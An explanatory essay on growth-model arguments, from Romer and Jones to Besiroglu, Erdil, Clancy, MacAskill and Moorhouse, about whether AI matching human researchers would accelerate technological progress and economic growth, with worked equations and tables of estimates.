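# Growth-model arguments that AI matching human researchers would speed up technological progress

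## How growth models explain technological progress

Growth economics studies why output per person rises over decades and centuries. Growth economists attribute most of the lasting rise to technology, also called total factor productivity, which is how much output an economy gets from given inputs of labour, machines and materials. Technology comes largely from research, so some growth economists and artificial intelligence (AI) forecasters argue that it will advance faster once AI can do the work of human researchers.

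Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, used growth models to study when AI that produces ideas could raise growth rates sharply, and what might prevent it. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, takes this possibility seriously but expects a long wait, because he argues that growth accelerates only after AI has taken over the vast majority of "weak links", the tasks that hold back all the others. Much of the dispute depends on one equation, which links research effort to the growth of technology.

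### Ideas as non-rival goods

A good is rival if one person's use of it stops someone else from using it. Computers are rival, so a company that wants to equip a million engineers must buy a million computers. The chain rule, a formula from calculus, is non-rival because once someone has discovered it, any number of engineers can use it at the same time.

Paul Romer (1990), in *Endogenous Technological Change*, built a theory of growth on this distinction, and later shared a Nobel prize for the work. In his account, the design of a machine is non-rival because anyone can copy it for almost nothing. A human skill, such as the ability to add, is rival because the person who has it can be in only one place at a time, and training a second person costs as much as training the first.

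Romer illustrates this with a firm that makes disk drives. The firm spends 10,000 hours of engineering time designing a 20-megabyte drive, then builds a factory, hires 100 workers and makes 100,000 drives a year. To double its output, it needs a second factory and another 100 workers, but not a second design. Suppose the firm had also doubled the engineering time to 20,000 hours and designed a 30-megabyte drive that the same factories could make. It would have doubled every input and tripled its yearly output of storage. Economists say production has increasing returns when doubling all inputs more than doubles output.

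Increasing returns matter for living standards because they make income per person depend on the total stock of ideas rather than on ideas per person. As Jones (2019) points out in *Paul Romer*, one more idea can make any number of workers more productive, whereas one more computer does so for only one worker. An economy that keeps adding to its stock of ideas therefore keeps getting richer per person, even if its population is growing.

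### The idea production function

The next step is to explain how fast the stock grows. Growth economists use an equation called the idea production function:

growth rate of A = θ × R^λ × A^(−β)

A is the technology level, and the left-hand side is its percentage growth per year. R is research effort, the total quantity of research work under way. Growth economists have usually counted it in people, but counting it in human-researcher equivalents allows it to include AI. A system doing the work of ten researchers then adds ten to R. The constant θ (theta) only sets the scale and does not affect the long-run growth rate.

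The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much of an increase in parallel research effort remains useful after accounting for duplicated work. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the growth rate at that moment. If λ is 0.5, doubling the number of researchers raises the growth rate by only 41 percent, because teams working at the same time partly repeat one another's work.

The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder further percentage growth becomes as technology advances. If β is 1, doubling the level of technology halves the growth rate that a fixed research effort can deliver. If β is 3, it cuts that rate to an eighth. Some papers write the same equation for the absolute increase in A, with an exponent φ (phi) equal to 1 − β. When β is between 0 and 1, past discoveries help later researchers make absolute improvements, but not enough to keep percentage growth constant.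 Absolute improvements get harder only when β exceeds 1.

In his own version, Romer set λ to 1 and β to 0. The growth rate then equals θ times R, so a constant number of researchers sustains constant growth forever. Research productivity rises in proportion to accumulated knowledge. For example, an engineer today may have no more education than one a century ago, but can draw on everything that others discovered in between. Romer conceded that under this assumption unbounded growth is "more like an assumption than a result", but defended the choice because he saw no evidence in recent history that research opportunities were running out.

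Jones (1998), in *Growth*, shows that if population, and with it the number of researchers, rises exponentially, Romer's equation makes the growth rate of income per person rise exponentially as well. With population growing 1 percent a year, the growth rate would double about every 70 years. But research effort expanded enormously in the twentieth century, and growth hardly changed. Jones (2002), in *Sources of U.S. Economic Growth in a World of Ideas*, puts the growth of American output per person at 1.75 percent a year from 1870 to 1929 and 1.95 percent from 1950 to 1994.

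### Steady growth and its dependence on population

In *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, Charles Jones (1995) had already concluded that Romer's prediction did not fit the record of the industrialised countries, and proposed a modified model. The modification amounts to letting β exceed zero, which changes what keeps growth going.

Consider a steady path, on which technology grows at a constant rate. Because that growth rate does not change, the product θ × R^λ × A^(−β) cannot change either. Rising effort pushes it up through R^λ, and rising technology pulls it down through A^β. The two must therefore grow at the same rate. R^λ grows at λ times the growth rate of R, and A^β grows at β times the growth rate of A, so:

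β × growth rate of A = λ × growth rate of R

growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of R = r × growth rate of R

The ratio r = λ/β is the returns to research, which is the percentage by which technology rises in the long run when research effort rises 1 percent. If r is 0.3 and research effort grows 4 percent a year, technology grows 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 percent a year.

Four percent is a realistic figure for the recent past. *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones 2021) reports that research employment in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, grew 4.1 percent a year between 1981 and 2003. From 2003 to 2018 it grew 2.8 percent a year. At the same r, that would support technology growth of only about 0.8 percent. Including China and Russia removes most of the slowdown, though it is unclear how much Chinese research has advanced the frontier and how much has gone into catching up.

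This theory is called semi-endogenous growth. Growth is endogenous, meaning that the model explains it, because it comes from research that people choose to do. But its long-run rate depends on population growth, which the model takes as given. Human research effort is the number of people multiplied by the share who do research. That share cannot exceed 100 percent, and once it levels off, research effort can grow only as fast as the population.

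Jones illustrates the point with a rough breakdown of American growth per person, which has been about 2 percent a year since the 1950s. Rising education contributed 0.5 percentage points, a larger employed share of the population 0.2, and better use of talent, mainly through less discrimination against women and Black Americans, 0.3. A rising share of people in research contributed 0.7. Population growth contributed only 0.3, but it is the only one of these sources without an upper limit. If the others levelled off, growth would fall to 0.3 percent a year.

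The split between the last two items is less certain than the rest, because Jones assumed returns to research of one third and labour force growth of 1 percent, then attributed the remainder to the research share. That share is still far from its ceiling, since fewer than 10 million of the world's more than 7 billion people work full-time in research. Population growth sets the final limit, but a rising research share can postpone it for a long time.

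Jones thinks improving the quality of researchers is unlikely to substitute for increasing their number. If each year of schooling makes a researcher 5 percent more productive, someone with twenty years of schooling is a much better researcher than someone with none, but that advantage doesn't keep growing. For quality to grow exponentially, children of parents with twice the skills would have to learn twice as much per hour at school, and there is essentially no evidence that they do.

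A more serious rival is a family of models from the late 1990s in which growth can continue without population growth. In these models, a larger economy develops more kinds of product, research spreads across them, and the effort per product stays the same. Jones shows that this result requires two coincidences, that the number of products grows exactly in proportion to population and that β is zero within each product line. If the number of products grows more slowly than population, growth explodes as in Romer's case. If it grows faster, growth depends on population again. Later evidence from individual technologies and firms suggests that β is above zero within product lines too, which counts against these models but does not rule them out.

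Economists still work with the semi-endogenous framework. In *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles*, Le Van, Nguyen-Trong and colleagues (2026) add machines and research spending to it and again find that long-run growth depends on population. They also find that an economy need not settle on its steady path, because innovation can swing between high and low periods if existing knowledge makes new ideas hard enough to find and old knowledge becomes obsolete. They offer the parameter values behind their most complex cycles as a stress test of the theory, so the result is hardly a forecast of such cycles, but it is a reason to treat the steady path as an idealisation.

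### Level effects, growth effects and acceleration

Claims that something will "speed up" technological progress can mean different things. A level effect is a one-time rise in technology, after which growth returns to its old rate. A growth effect is a lasting rise in the growth rate. Acceleration means that the growth rate keeps rising.

The example with r at 0.3 shows how much these differ. It assumes that λ is 1, which makes β about 3.3, and that technology starts on the steady path, growing 1.2 percent a year. The table shows the growth rate of technology, in percent a year, after different changes to research effort. The figures come from applying Jones's solution of the idea production function to these values.

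| Research effort | At once | After 10 years | After 25 years | After 50 years | After 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps growing 4 percent a year | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| Stops growing | 1.20 | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| Doubles overnight, then grows 4 percent a year | 2.40 | 1.80 | 1.47 | 1.29 | 1.21 |
| Grows 8 percent a year from now on | 1.20 | 1.66 | 2.11 | 2.36 | 2.40 |

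In Jones's model, the overnight doubling permanently raises the level of technology but only temporarily raises its growth rate. Growth doubles on the first day, then loses half of the gain in ten years and nearly all of it in a century. Technology ends up 23 percent higher than it would otherwise have been (2 to the power 0.3 is 1.23), and about 16 of those 23 points arrive within the first 25 years. In Romer's model, the same doubling would have doubled the growth rate permanently. Similarly, a subsidy that permanently raises the share of people in research permanently raises growth in Romer's model but raises only the level of technology in Jones's.

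Raising the growth of research effort from 4 to 8 percent a year increases the growth rate of technology, but this growth effect takes decades to appear in full. It lasts only as long as effort keeps growing 8 percent a year. The number of human researchers could not grow that fast for long, because it would double about every nine years.

A level effect can look like a growth effect for longer than a human lifetime, depending on β. In Jones's calculations, if technology is growing 2 percent a year and slowing toward a steady 1 percent, growth takes 14 years to fall halfway, to 1.5 percent, when β is 3. It takes 203 years when β is 0.2, which is roughly the estimate for computer chips. A one-time jump in research effort could therefore speed up progress briefly in one field and for centuries in another.

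The second row of the table shows what happens when the research workforce stops growing. Technology still advances, but after a century it is only 62 percent above its starting point, whereas steady growth would have more than tripled it. If the workforce instead shrank by 1 percent a year, technology would never rise more than 62 percent above its starting point. Birth rates in high-income countries as a group are already too low to keep their populations from shrinking in the long run without immigration.

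Growth does not accelerate in any row of the table. With β above zero, the growth rate can keep rising only if research effort grows ever faster. A population growing at a steady rate cannot supply that effort, but a feedback loop in which better technology funds more research might, if r is large enough.

An input is accumulable if an economy can increase it by spending output on it, as it does with machines. Human researchers are not accumulable, because richer societies no longer have more children, so they do not complete a feedback loop between ideas and output. AI that could replace researchers would be accumulable. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021) describes the loop that might follow, in which more ideas raise output, more output pays for more AI systems, and those systems find more ideas.

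## What Besiroglu argues in his interviews

Tamay Besiroglu, who studies the economics of AI, defended a version of this feedback loop in four long conversations between 2023 and 2025. He co-founded Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, and later Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work. His main conclusion is about the whole economy rather than research alone. He thinks AI that can replace human workers would probably cause explosive growth, meaning growth at about ten times the recent rate, or roughly 30 percent a year worldwide.

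Besiroglu debated that claim with Matt Clancy in *The Great Inflection*, published in the magazine *Asterisk* in June 2023. Clancy, an economist who reviews research on innovation, took the sceptical side. Besiroglu gave his fullest account in about mid-2024, in an interview for the podcast Hear This Idea titled *Tamay Besiroglu on Explosive Growth from AI*. He went over it again with two colleagues around the end of that year in Epoch AI's *Epoch After Hours*. In April 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed him and Ege Erdil, his co-founder at Mechanize, in *AGI is still 30 years away*. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) work out the mathematics behind these conversations in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*.

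Besiroglu offers three arguments, each assuming less about what AI can do than the one before. The first assumes that AI can do everything people do, including research. The second does not assume that AI can do research, and the third allows that humans may keep some tasks permanently.

### AI researchers restore increasing returns

Besiroglu starts by arguing that if a country built a second copy of every factory, office and machine, and doubled its workforce to staff them, its output should double. But the copy would also include a second set of researchers, whose discoveries would raise productivity in both halves, so the whole economy would have increasing returns, like Romer's disk-drive firm.

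Besiroglu argues that increasing returns made growth accelerate for most of history. Larger harvests fed more people, more people had more ideas, and better ideas made the next harvests larger. This feedback loop broke when people stopped having more children as they grew richer, and he argues that AI workers would restore it.

Erdil and Besiroglu turn this into a test. Let d be the percentage by which output rises when all accumulable inputs rise 1 percent and technology stays the same. If research effort also rises 1 percent, technology eventually rises r percent, which adds another r percent to output. Growth accelerates if r + d is greater than 1, because each round of reinvestment then raises output by a larger percentage than it raised inputs.

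Duplication suggests that d is about 1. The calculation uses 0.32 for r, an estimate for the American economy by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. The sum is 1.32, so doubling every input would eventually multiply output by 2 to the power 1.32, or about 2.5. d could fall to 0.68, well below 1, before acceleration stopped.

The test also shows why growth isn't accelerating now. In the calculations, machines have a weight of 0.3 in production and labour has 0.7. As long as nobody can buy more human workers, d is only 0.3, and adding all of r brings the sum to just 0.62. AI labour would raise d from 0.3 to 1. The argument therefore depends mostly on making labour in general something that can be accumulated, and less on research.

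Besiroglu told Hear This Idea that AI "just needs to match human performance" to speed up technological progress. His argument doesn't rely on superhuman speed, intelligence or coordination. He adds that any technology for turning money into workers would be enough, such as computer simulations of human brains or even artificial wombs. The acceleration comes from the number of workers, which could grow as fast as the economy could build chips.

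Besiroglu's condition of matching human performance is still demanding. It requires AI that can stand in for people across the economy, with robots for physical work. That goes well beyond parity, the point at which AI can do the work of human researchers at least as well and at no greater cost. If AI reached parity in research but could do nothing else, d would stay near 0.3 and the sum near 0.62. Research would speed up, but on these numbers growth would not keep accelerating.

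Besiroglu finds this the most persuasive of his arguments, mainly because he thinks the growth models behind it explain both the long acceleration before the twentieth century and the steady growth since. He knows of no rival theory that does as well. He grants that institutions matter but doubts that they explain the pattern.

Besiroglu told Hear This Idea that the models predict growth close to the rate of population growth, and that today's 3 percent growth fits that prediction. But in Jones's breakdown of American growth, population accounts for only 0.3 of the 2 percentage points of growth per person, and most of the rest comes from sources that must eventually run out. He also concedes that much of the evidence on the distant past relies on population estimates from the 1970s, which he calls "not great".

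### A digital workforce with fixed technology

If AI could instead do every job except research, and technology stood still, output could keep growing at a constant rate, but growth would not accelerate. Building more machines normally brings smaller and smaller gains, because each new machine has fewer people to work it. An economy that can also buy AI workers avoids this by adding workers and machines in step.

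How high the growth rate rises depends on two numbers, the share of output that the economy invests (s) and the price in dollars of one AI worker (c). Using American figures for output, employment and capital in 2019, Erdil and Besiroglu find that:

growth rate = 1,262 × s × c^(−0.7)

They put c at about $15,000 by assuming that AI software will be as efficient as the human brain, taking a rough estimate that the brain performs 10^15 operations a second, and applying the hardware prices of the time. The formula then gives a growth rate of about 1.5 × s. An economy that invested 20 percent of its output, which is normal for a Western country, would grow 30 percent a year.

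The result is sensitive to the price. A higher but still credible estimate of the brain's computing power, 10^16 operations a second, raises c to $150,000, and growth then reaches 30 percent only if the economy invests everything it produces. Robots would add to the cost. The formula also ignores wear and tear. If 30 percent of chips and machines wore out each year, the economy would have to invest 40 percent of its output, a rate that some East Asian countries have reached. That much wear is realistic for chips, since the cost estimate assumes they are used for three years.

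But the authors expect the cost of computing to halve about every two and a half years, which would reduce $150,000 to roughly $9,400 in a decade.

Besiroglu was more optimistic in conversation, telling Hear This Idea that AI workers costing around $100,000 a year could still produce explosive growth if the economy invested enough. By the formula, a one-off price of $100,000 would require investing three quarters of all output, and a yearly cost of that size would require more. In later interviews, he compared a chip's price with a human wage and estimated that a chip able to do a person's job would pay for itself in about a year.

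Another objection is that more workers with the same technology only make more of the same things. Erdil and Besiroglu partly accept this, and think explosive growth would be significantly harder to reach if AI could not speed up research. But they point out that raising everyone to the living standard of a country's richest residents would multiply output many times over without any new invention. Besiroglu does expect technology to advance, but he uses the example to show that explosive growth doesn't depend on increasing returns.

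### A level effect large enough to look like explosive growth

The last argument allows for tasks that AI never takes over. Besiroglu told Hear This Idea that automating 80 or 90 percent of tasks could multiply output a hundredfold or a thousandfold, even after allowing for bottlenecks in the rest. This would raise the level of output without permanently raising its growth rate, but a large enough rise over a short enough period requires very fast growth while it lasts.

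The table shows the average yearly growth, in percent, that different one-time rises in output imply.

| Rise in output | Over 10 years | Over 20 years | Over 30 years | Over 80 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 26 | 12 | 8 | 3 |
| 100 times | 58 | 26 | 17 | 6 |
| 1,000 times | 100 | 41 | 26 | 9 |

Besiroglu suggests the rise would take two or three decades. Only a thousandfold rise in 20 years would average more than 30 percent growth a year, though all the hundredfold and thousandfold cases would be far outside modern experience. Growth would probably be uneven. If tasks depend heavily on one another, automating the last few removes the last bottlenecks, so most of the gain comes late. A rise that averaged 17 percent a year could then include some years well above 30 percent.

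Erdil and Besiroglu call this a "worst-case scenario" argument and trust it least. The largest figures require AI to supply practically unlimited work on every automated task. If AI only multiplied the amount of work tenfold, output could rise at most tenfold. They estimated that all the computing hardware in the world at the time could run at most about 100 million simulated workers, far fewer than the human workforce. They also have no good evidence on what share of tasks would stay with humans.

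### The probabilities

Besiroglu has given several numerical estimates about explosive growth, and Clancy has given one range. For every estimate, they assume that AI able to do most human work already exists.

| Date | Source | Chance of explosive growth |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | Besiroglu, opening the debate with Clancy | 65 percent |
| June 2023 | Besiroglu, closing the debate | 25 to 75 percent |
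| June 2023 | Clancy | 10 to 20 percent |
| 2023, revised 2024 | Erdil and Besiroglu | 33 to 66 percent |
| About mid-2024 | Besiroglu, in Hear This Idea | about 75 percent |

The debate's definition required growth of at least ten times the past century's average for at least a decade, while Erdil and Besiroglu require only a single year in which world output exceeds its previous peak by 30 percent. Part of the rise from 65 to 75 percent could therefore reflect an easier target. Even so, 75 percent is above the range in Besiroglu's paper with Erdil. The "maybe 50 percent" in the Epoch AI podcast is Erdil's figure.

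Besiroglu also told Hear This Idea that the unconditional chance of explosive growth this century is "close to 80 percent." That is hard to reconcile with his conditional estimate of 75 percent, because explosive growth should be less likely when the necessary AI might never arrive. In 2023 he had put the chance of such AI this century at about 80 percent. Multiplying that by 75 percent gives 60 percent, which is probably closer to what his other statements imply.

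Clancy expects AI to raise growth, but not tenfold. Growth of 20 percent a year for ten years would fit about 90 years of ordinary progress into a decade, and he thinks economists' models are unreliable that far outside experience. American growth per person stayed near 2 percent a year while electricity, chemistry and computers each transformed daily life, and while people kept automating tasks and moving displaced workers to the tasks that remained.

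He therefore thinks explosive growth requires either much faster automation or the automation of everything. He doubts that either will happen soon, because of what he calls "a billion little bottlenecks". Crops and clinical trials take time, some jobs leave no written record for AI to learn from, many professions require licences, and audiences like to see human performers. His argument depends on these obstacles adding up, since no single one would be enough. The parts of the economy that AI did speed up might also become so cheap that they made up very little of total output.

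Besiroglu replied that earlier machines each automated a small slice of production and forced firms to reorganise around them, whereas AI that can do whatever a person can could take over many tasks at once. He added that buying more computing power can replace some of the human ingenuity that automation used to require. Clancy answered that the computing power used in AI had already grown enormously in the previous decade without economic growth speeding up.

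Besiroglu's estimate of 65 percent and Clancy's of 10 to 20 percent differ partly because the two men read the premise differently. Besiroglu asks what would follow if AI could do nearly every task. Clancy's bottlenecks are largely reasons why AI would not master those tasks, or why the economy would be slow to hand them over, so someone could accept Besiroglu's growth model in full and still share Clancy's forecast.

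### Nine counterarguments

Erdil and Besiroglu rate nine reasons why explosive growth might not follow from AI that can do most human work. Their verbal ratings correspond to these ranges:

| Counterargument | Chance that it blocks explosive growth |
|---|---|
| Regulation holds AI back | 10 to 33 percent |
| Another input, such as land or energy, runs short | 10 to 33 percent |
| AI takes over tasks too slowly | 10 to 33 percent |
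| AI is too hard to control for firms to rely on it | 10 to 33 percent |
| Official statistics miss the growth | 10 to 33 percent |
| New ideas become too hard to find | 1 to 10 percent |
| People prefer goods and services from other humans | 1 to 10 percent |
| AI turns out like earlier technologies, which did not speed up growth | 1 to 10 percent |
| Physical limits stop growth | 1 to 10 percent |

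Epoch AI's plain-language summary, *Explosive Growth from AI*, singles out regulation, slow automation and the difficulty of controlling AI as the most serious objections.

Their treatment of scarce inputs shows how rough some of these ratings are. Growth sped up about thirtyfold from the agricultural era until human population growth became the limit. From that one case they calculate a 40 percent chance that some new limit would appear before growth sped up another tenfold. They then lower the figure, because the world could use about a thousand times more energy and build on about a hundred times more land before reaching the planet's limits. That covers the two most obvious scarce inputs, but an unforeseen one could still stop the acceleration.

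Each objection looks weak when rated on its own, but together they matter a good deal. If the nine risks were independent, the chance of avoiding all of them would be between 9 and 57 percent. The authors' overall range is higher, at 33 to 66 percent, because they expect the risks to rise and fall together. If large numbers of AI workers are very good at solving problems, they could probably find ways around most of the obstacles, but if they are less useful, several obstacles would hold at once. The conclusion depends on this assumption, which is plausible but is a judgement rather than a measurement.

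### Research as one input among several

By 2025 Besiroglu had shifted his emphasis, telling Patel that "intelligence explosion", a common name for AI rapidly improving itself, was "not a very useful concept". He compared it to calling the Industrial Revolution a "horsepower explosion". Engines became far more powerful, but farming, transport, law, finance and cities changed at the same time, and growth depended on all of them.

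He applies the same reasoning to invention. Nobody in 2005 had a design for the solar panel of 2025, because people improved the panels while building and selling them. A firm developing a semiconductor needs suppliers of pure materials, workers to help with the experiments, and enough customers to pay for the work. Very fast growth therefore requires research, but the economy must expand capital, supply chains and demand alongside it. Erdil went further and called research less important than some of the other inputs.

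This fits the test that r + d must exceed 1. Research contributes only 0.32 to the sum of 1.32, and the expansion of everything else contributes the remaining 1. If research effort rose tenfold and then stopped growing, it would have only a level effect, leaving technology about 2.1 times higher (10 to the power 0.32).

The shift matters most for the software-only loop, in which AI improves AI software, producing more or better AI researchers, while the stock of chips stays fixed. Besiroglu doubts that this loop would run away, partly because he thinks software progress depends on computing power for experiments. But his doubt also depends on his expectation of slow progress. In April 2025 he expected AI to be able to do everything a remote worker does by roughly 2040, about five years earlier than Erdil did. When Patel asked him to suppose that human-level AI arrived in 2027, he called the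 chance of a software-only loop "quite high", because AI arriving that early would suggest that software was progressing rapidly.

He told Patel that he still expected explosive growth once AI could flexibly substitute for people, and complained that economists who objected to the idea rarely put numbers on the bottlenecks they cited. By then he had a commercial interest in the question, since he was launching Mechanize, and Patel disclosed his own investment in the company. The probabilities in the table date from before then.

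In October 2025 Besiroglu spoke in Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Why Economists and AI Experts Disagree About the Future*, a seminar on why economists expect growth to continue at about 2 percent a year while many leading AI researchers expect far more. In 2024 he had said he thought economists disagreed because they refused to consider AI that could broadly replace workers and pictured that year's language models lasting for decades. This doesn't fully explain Clancy's view, since Clancy agreed to discuss such AI and still put the chance of explosive growth at 10 to 20 percent.

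### Assumptions to check

Only the increasing-returns argument implies that technology will advance faster. A growing digital workforce could produce 30 percent growth with no technological progress, and the level effect requires AI to take over tasks but not to invent anything. The assumptions behind the increasing-returns argument are therefore the ones that matter most for whether AI researchers would speed up invention.

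The argument assumes that AI can do all of a researcher's job at no more than a researcher's cost, and that a thousand copies add about as much research effort as a thousand people. If humans must still do some tasks, or if the copies must share limited computing power and laboratory equipment, the copies add less research effort than the same number of people would.

It also needs a value for r. Besiroglu told Hear This Idea that existing estimates of the returns to research are "not great", and that the figure for the whole economy rests on effectively three data points. If r were 0.1 instead of 0.32, d would have to exceed 0.9 for growth to accelerate, which leaves little room for any scarce input.

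The value of d is also uncertain. It is close to 1 only if AI can replace labour throughout the economy and no other important input is in fixed supply. If inputs that money cannot expand, such as land or human approval, had a combined weight of more than about a third in production, d would fall below 0.68 and the acceleration would stop, even with r at 0.32.

For the loop to work in practice, firms must also choose to spend a large part of their growing income on chips, power stations and AI research, and suppliers must be able to deliver them fast enough. Finally, the equations must hold at growth rates ten times higher than those economists used to estimate them. Clancy doubts this most, and Besiroglu's best evidence for it is the long acceleration of growth before the twentieth century.

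## Defining parity and counting AI researchers

Besiroglu counts a thousand AI researchers as a thousand additions to research effort. Checking this requires knowing what qualifies as an AI researcher and how many a given amount of computing power can run. Forecasters and AI companies use "matching human researchers" to mean quite different achievements, some of which matter much more in a growth model than others.

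### Tasks, jobs and costs

Most evidence about AI concerns single tasks, such as writing a program or proving a stated theorem. A research job also includes choosing problems, checking results and deciding what to do next, so matching people on single tasks does not make a system a researcher. At Anthropic, which develops Claude, the model was writing 80 percent of the code by June 2026. People still had to review it, and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that this review had become the constraint.

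How much such a system helps depends on the rest of the job. Kwa, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, tried to infer how much faster Anthropic's researchers work from how much more code they produce. The discussion of that analysis considers engineers who used to spend half their time on coding, when nothing can speed up or replace the other half. Even instant coding would at most double their output. In the idea production function, parity on tasks makes each human researcher more productive, up to a ceiling set by the tasks left to humans, but it doesn't justify adding AI systems to the count of researchers.

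Parity on whole jobs is a stricter standard. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, defines it by whether a company would rather give up its human workers or its AI. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) use "Automated Coder" for AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) say a company has a "Superhuman AI Researcher" when it would rather fire all its researchers and rely on AI than employ the best researchers in the world without any AI.

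A company could pass either test and still do best with a mixed team of people and AI. But once AI can do the whole job, a growth model can count AI systems alongside people as part of research effort.

The number of AI researchers a budget can support depends on what each one costs. Suppose a research institute spends $1 billion a year and employs 5,000 people at $200,000 each. If an AI system that does the same job as one person costs $2 million a year, the budget covers only 500 of them, and switching to AI would cut research effort by nine tenths. At $20,000 a year, the budget covers 50,000. AI that cost somewhat more than people would still be an input that investment could build up, but each dollar would add less research effort than a dollar spent on people.

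AI researchers could match human researchers in ability but still be too expensive to matter for a while, so parity includes a condition on cost.

### From computing power to researchers

The number of AI researchers equals the computing power available to run them divided by the computing power each one needs. Erdil and Besiroglu's ceiling of about 100 million simulated workers is an estimate of this kind. The estimate is very uncertain because nobody knows how much computing power a human-level AI researcher will need.

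The philosopher Will MacAskill and his co-author Fin Moorhouse avoid this problem in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) by calculating growth rates instead of totals. The number of AI researchers doubles if the available computing power doubles, or if each researcher comes to need half as much, whatever the starting number. The paper combines three trends.

MacAskill and Moorhouse begin with training compute, the computing power used to create a model. In the largest training runs, it had grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010. Better algorithms also cut the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about threefold a year. Multiplying the two gives the growth of effective training compute, which *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) defines as how much more computing power developers would have needed to match a newer model using an older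 model's algorithms. For example, if a new model uses twice the computing power and its algorithms need half as much for the same result, effective compute has risen fourfold. The two trends multiply to 13.5-fold a year, which MacAskill and Moorhouse round down to 10.

Next, they assume that doubling effective training compute roughly halves the cost of running a model of given ability, so running costs should fall tenfold a year. Prices are one way to check this estimate. In late 2022, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 cost $20 per million tokens (the word fragments that language models process). By early 2025, a model that scored better on a broad knowledge test cost about $0.04 per million tokens, 500 times less.

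The computing power for running models, called inference compute, was growing about 2.5-fold a year. With ten times as many AI researchers per chip and 2.5 times as much chip capacity each year, the AI research population could grow 25-fold a year.

MacAskill and Moorhouse then ask how long this could last. The table gives their estimates as yearly multiples, so 2 means doubling every year and 1 means no growth.

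| | Trend in early 2025 | Next decade, no software-only loop | Next decade, with the loop | Decade after parity, conservative | Decade after parity, aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 4.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1 | 2 |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 3 | 2 | 8 | 2.5 | 5 |
| Inference compute | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2 | 2.5 |
| AI research effort | at least 25 | at least 12 | at least 50 | 5 | 25 |
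| Human researchers | 1.04 | 1.04 | 1.04 | 1.04 | 1.04 |

In the conservative case, AI reaches parity just as power shortages stop training runs from growing, and AI does not speed up its own improvement. Research effort from AI still grows 5-fold a year, or about 10 million-fold in ten years. In the aggressive case, AI reaches parity early and speeds up its own improvement through software alone, so growth stays at 25-fold a year.

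The paper describes these rates as 100 and 600 times faster than human growth, because 2,400 percent is 600 times 4 percent. This comparison exaggerates the difference for a growth model, in which effort compounds. At 4 percent a year, human research effort doubles about every 18 years. At 25-fold a year, AI effort would double about every 11 weeks, which makes its compound growth rate about 80 times higher. In the conservative case, it would be about 40 times higher.

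MacAskill and Moorhouse define "parity" as the point when AI adds as much to research as doubling the number of human researchers would. Because this depends on the total amount of AI research, parity could come well after the first AI system that can do a researcher's job. Even very fast growth in AI research could have little effect at first. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine starting with 100,000 expert-level AI researchers, compared with about 10 million human ones. If the number of AI researchers grew 25-fold a year, there would be 2.5 million after one year, and total research effort would have risen only 28 percent. In the second year it would rise almost sixfold. With 5-fold annual growth, AI would take nearly three years to catch up with the human total.

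### Weak points in the conversion

MacAskill and Moorhouse note in a footnote that running costs may fall more slowly than they assume. Developers get the most from a training budget when they increase a model's size and its training data together, so a model half the size needs half the data and a quarter of the training compute. A fourfold gain in effective training compute therefore only halves the cost of running a model of given ability, and a tenfold gain cuts it by a factor of 3.2. On that rule, the AI research population would grow about 8-fold a year instead of 25-fold, and the range after parity would shrink from 5–25 to 3–8.

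The same footnote cites experiments with a simple board game in which better training reduced running costs even more than one for one. The fall in prices also supports the higher figure, but only weakly, because it is measured between a model with 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) and one with 8 billion. A small model that does well on a knowledge test may still be far worse at sustained research.

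A chip that is training a new model cannot run AI researchers at the same time. The inference estimate starts from the stock of Nvidia chips, which had grown about 2.3-fold a year. It assumes that developers keep the same split of computing power between training and inference, and that research keeps the same share of inference. That share could jump if companies moved chips from customers to research, but a one-time tenfold jump would add no more than about nine months of growth at the 25-fold annual rate.

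Developers can also use better training to run either more models of the same ability or fewer, better ones. MacAskill and Moorhouse count only the first option, though they note that users mostly prefer models near the best available. They think leaving out the second option makes their estimate cautious, since exceptional human researchers can be hundreds of times more productive than their colleagues. That is plausible, but it relies on a judgement rather than a calculation of how much research a smarter model does. If developers chose fewer, better models, the number of AI researchers might grow slowly even while research effort grew fast.

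The hardest problem is that copies of one model think alike. If a thousand copies try the same approaches to a problem, they add much less than a thousand people with different training and hunches, so lambda would be lower for AI than for humans. MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that effort rises in line with the number of AI researchers, but concede "room for disagreement" about this. They also cite research suggesting that about half of the apparent duplication among humans arises because expanding fields recruit less able people. The thousandth copy of a model is as able as the first, so lambda could instead be higher for AI, but nobody has yet measured which effect is larger.

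These doubts affect the size of the estimate more than its direction. Even at the low end, AI research effort would grow about threefold a year, doubling roughly every seven months. The number of human scientists could not plausibly grow nearly that fast. But the calculation assumes that AI can do the job.

### How close parity is in late 2026

On some research tasks, AI has already gone further than specialists had. In 2008 Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis posed a conjecture about when quantum computers can be exponentially faster than ordinary ones. In November 2026 the start-up Physical Superintelligence announced that its research system, running an unreleased Anthropic model, had proved the conjecture. Clark reports in *Import AI 480* that the system had a complete proof on the third day of its run. The proof passed verification in Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof,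 and the system then improved the result twice.

This is high-quality original research, done with far more independence than AI had a few years ago. But mathematics suits AI unusually well because a computer can check the answer, and in this case people had already stated the problem. The proof shows parity on a very difficult task, and is weaker evidence of parity across whole research jobs.

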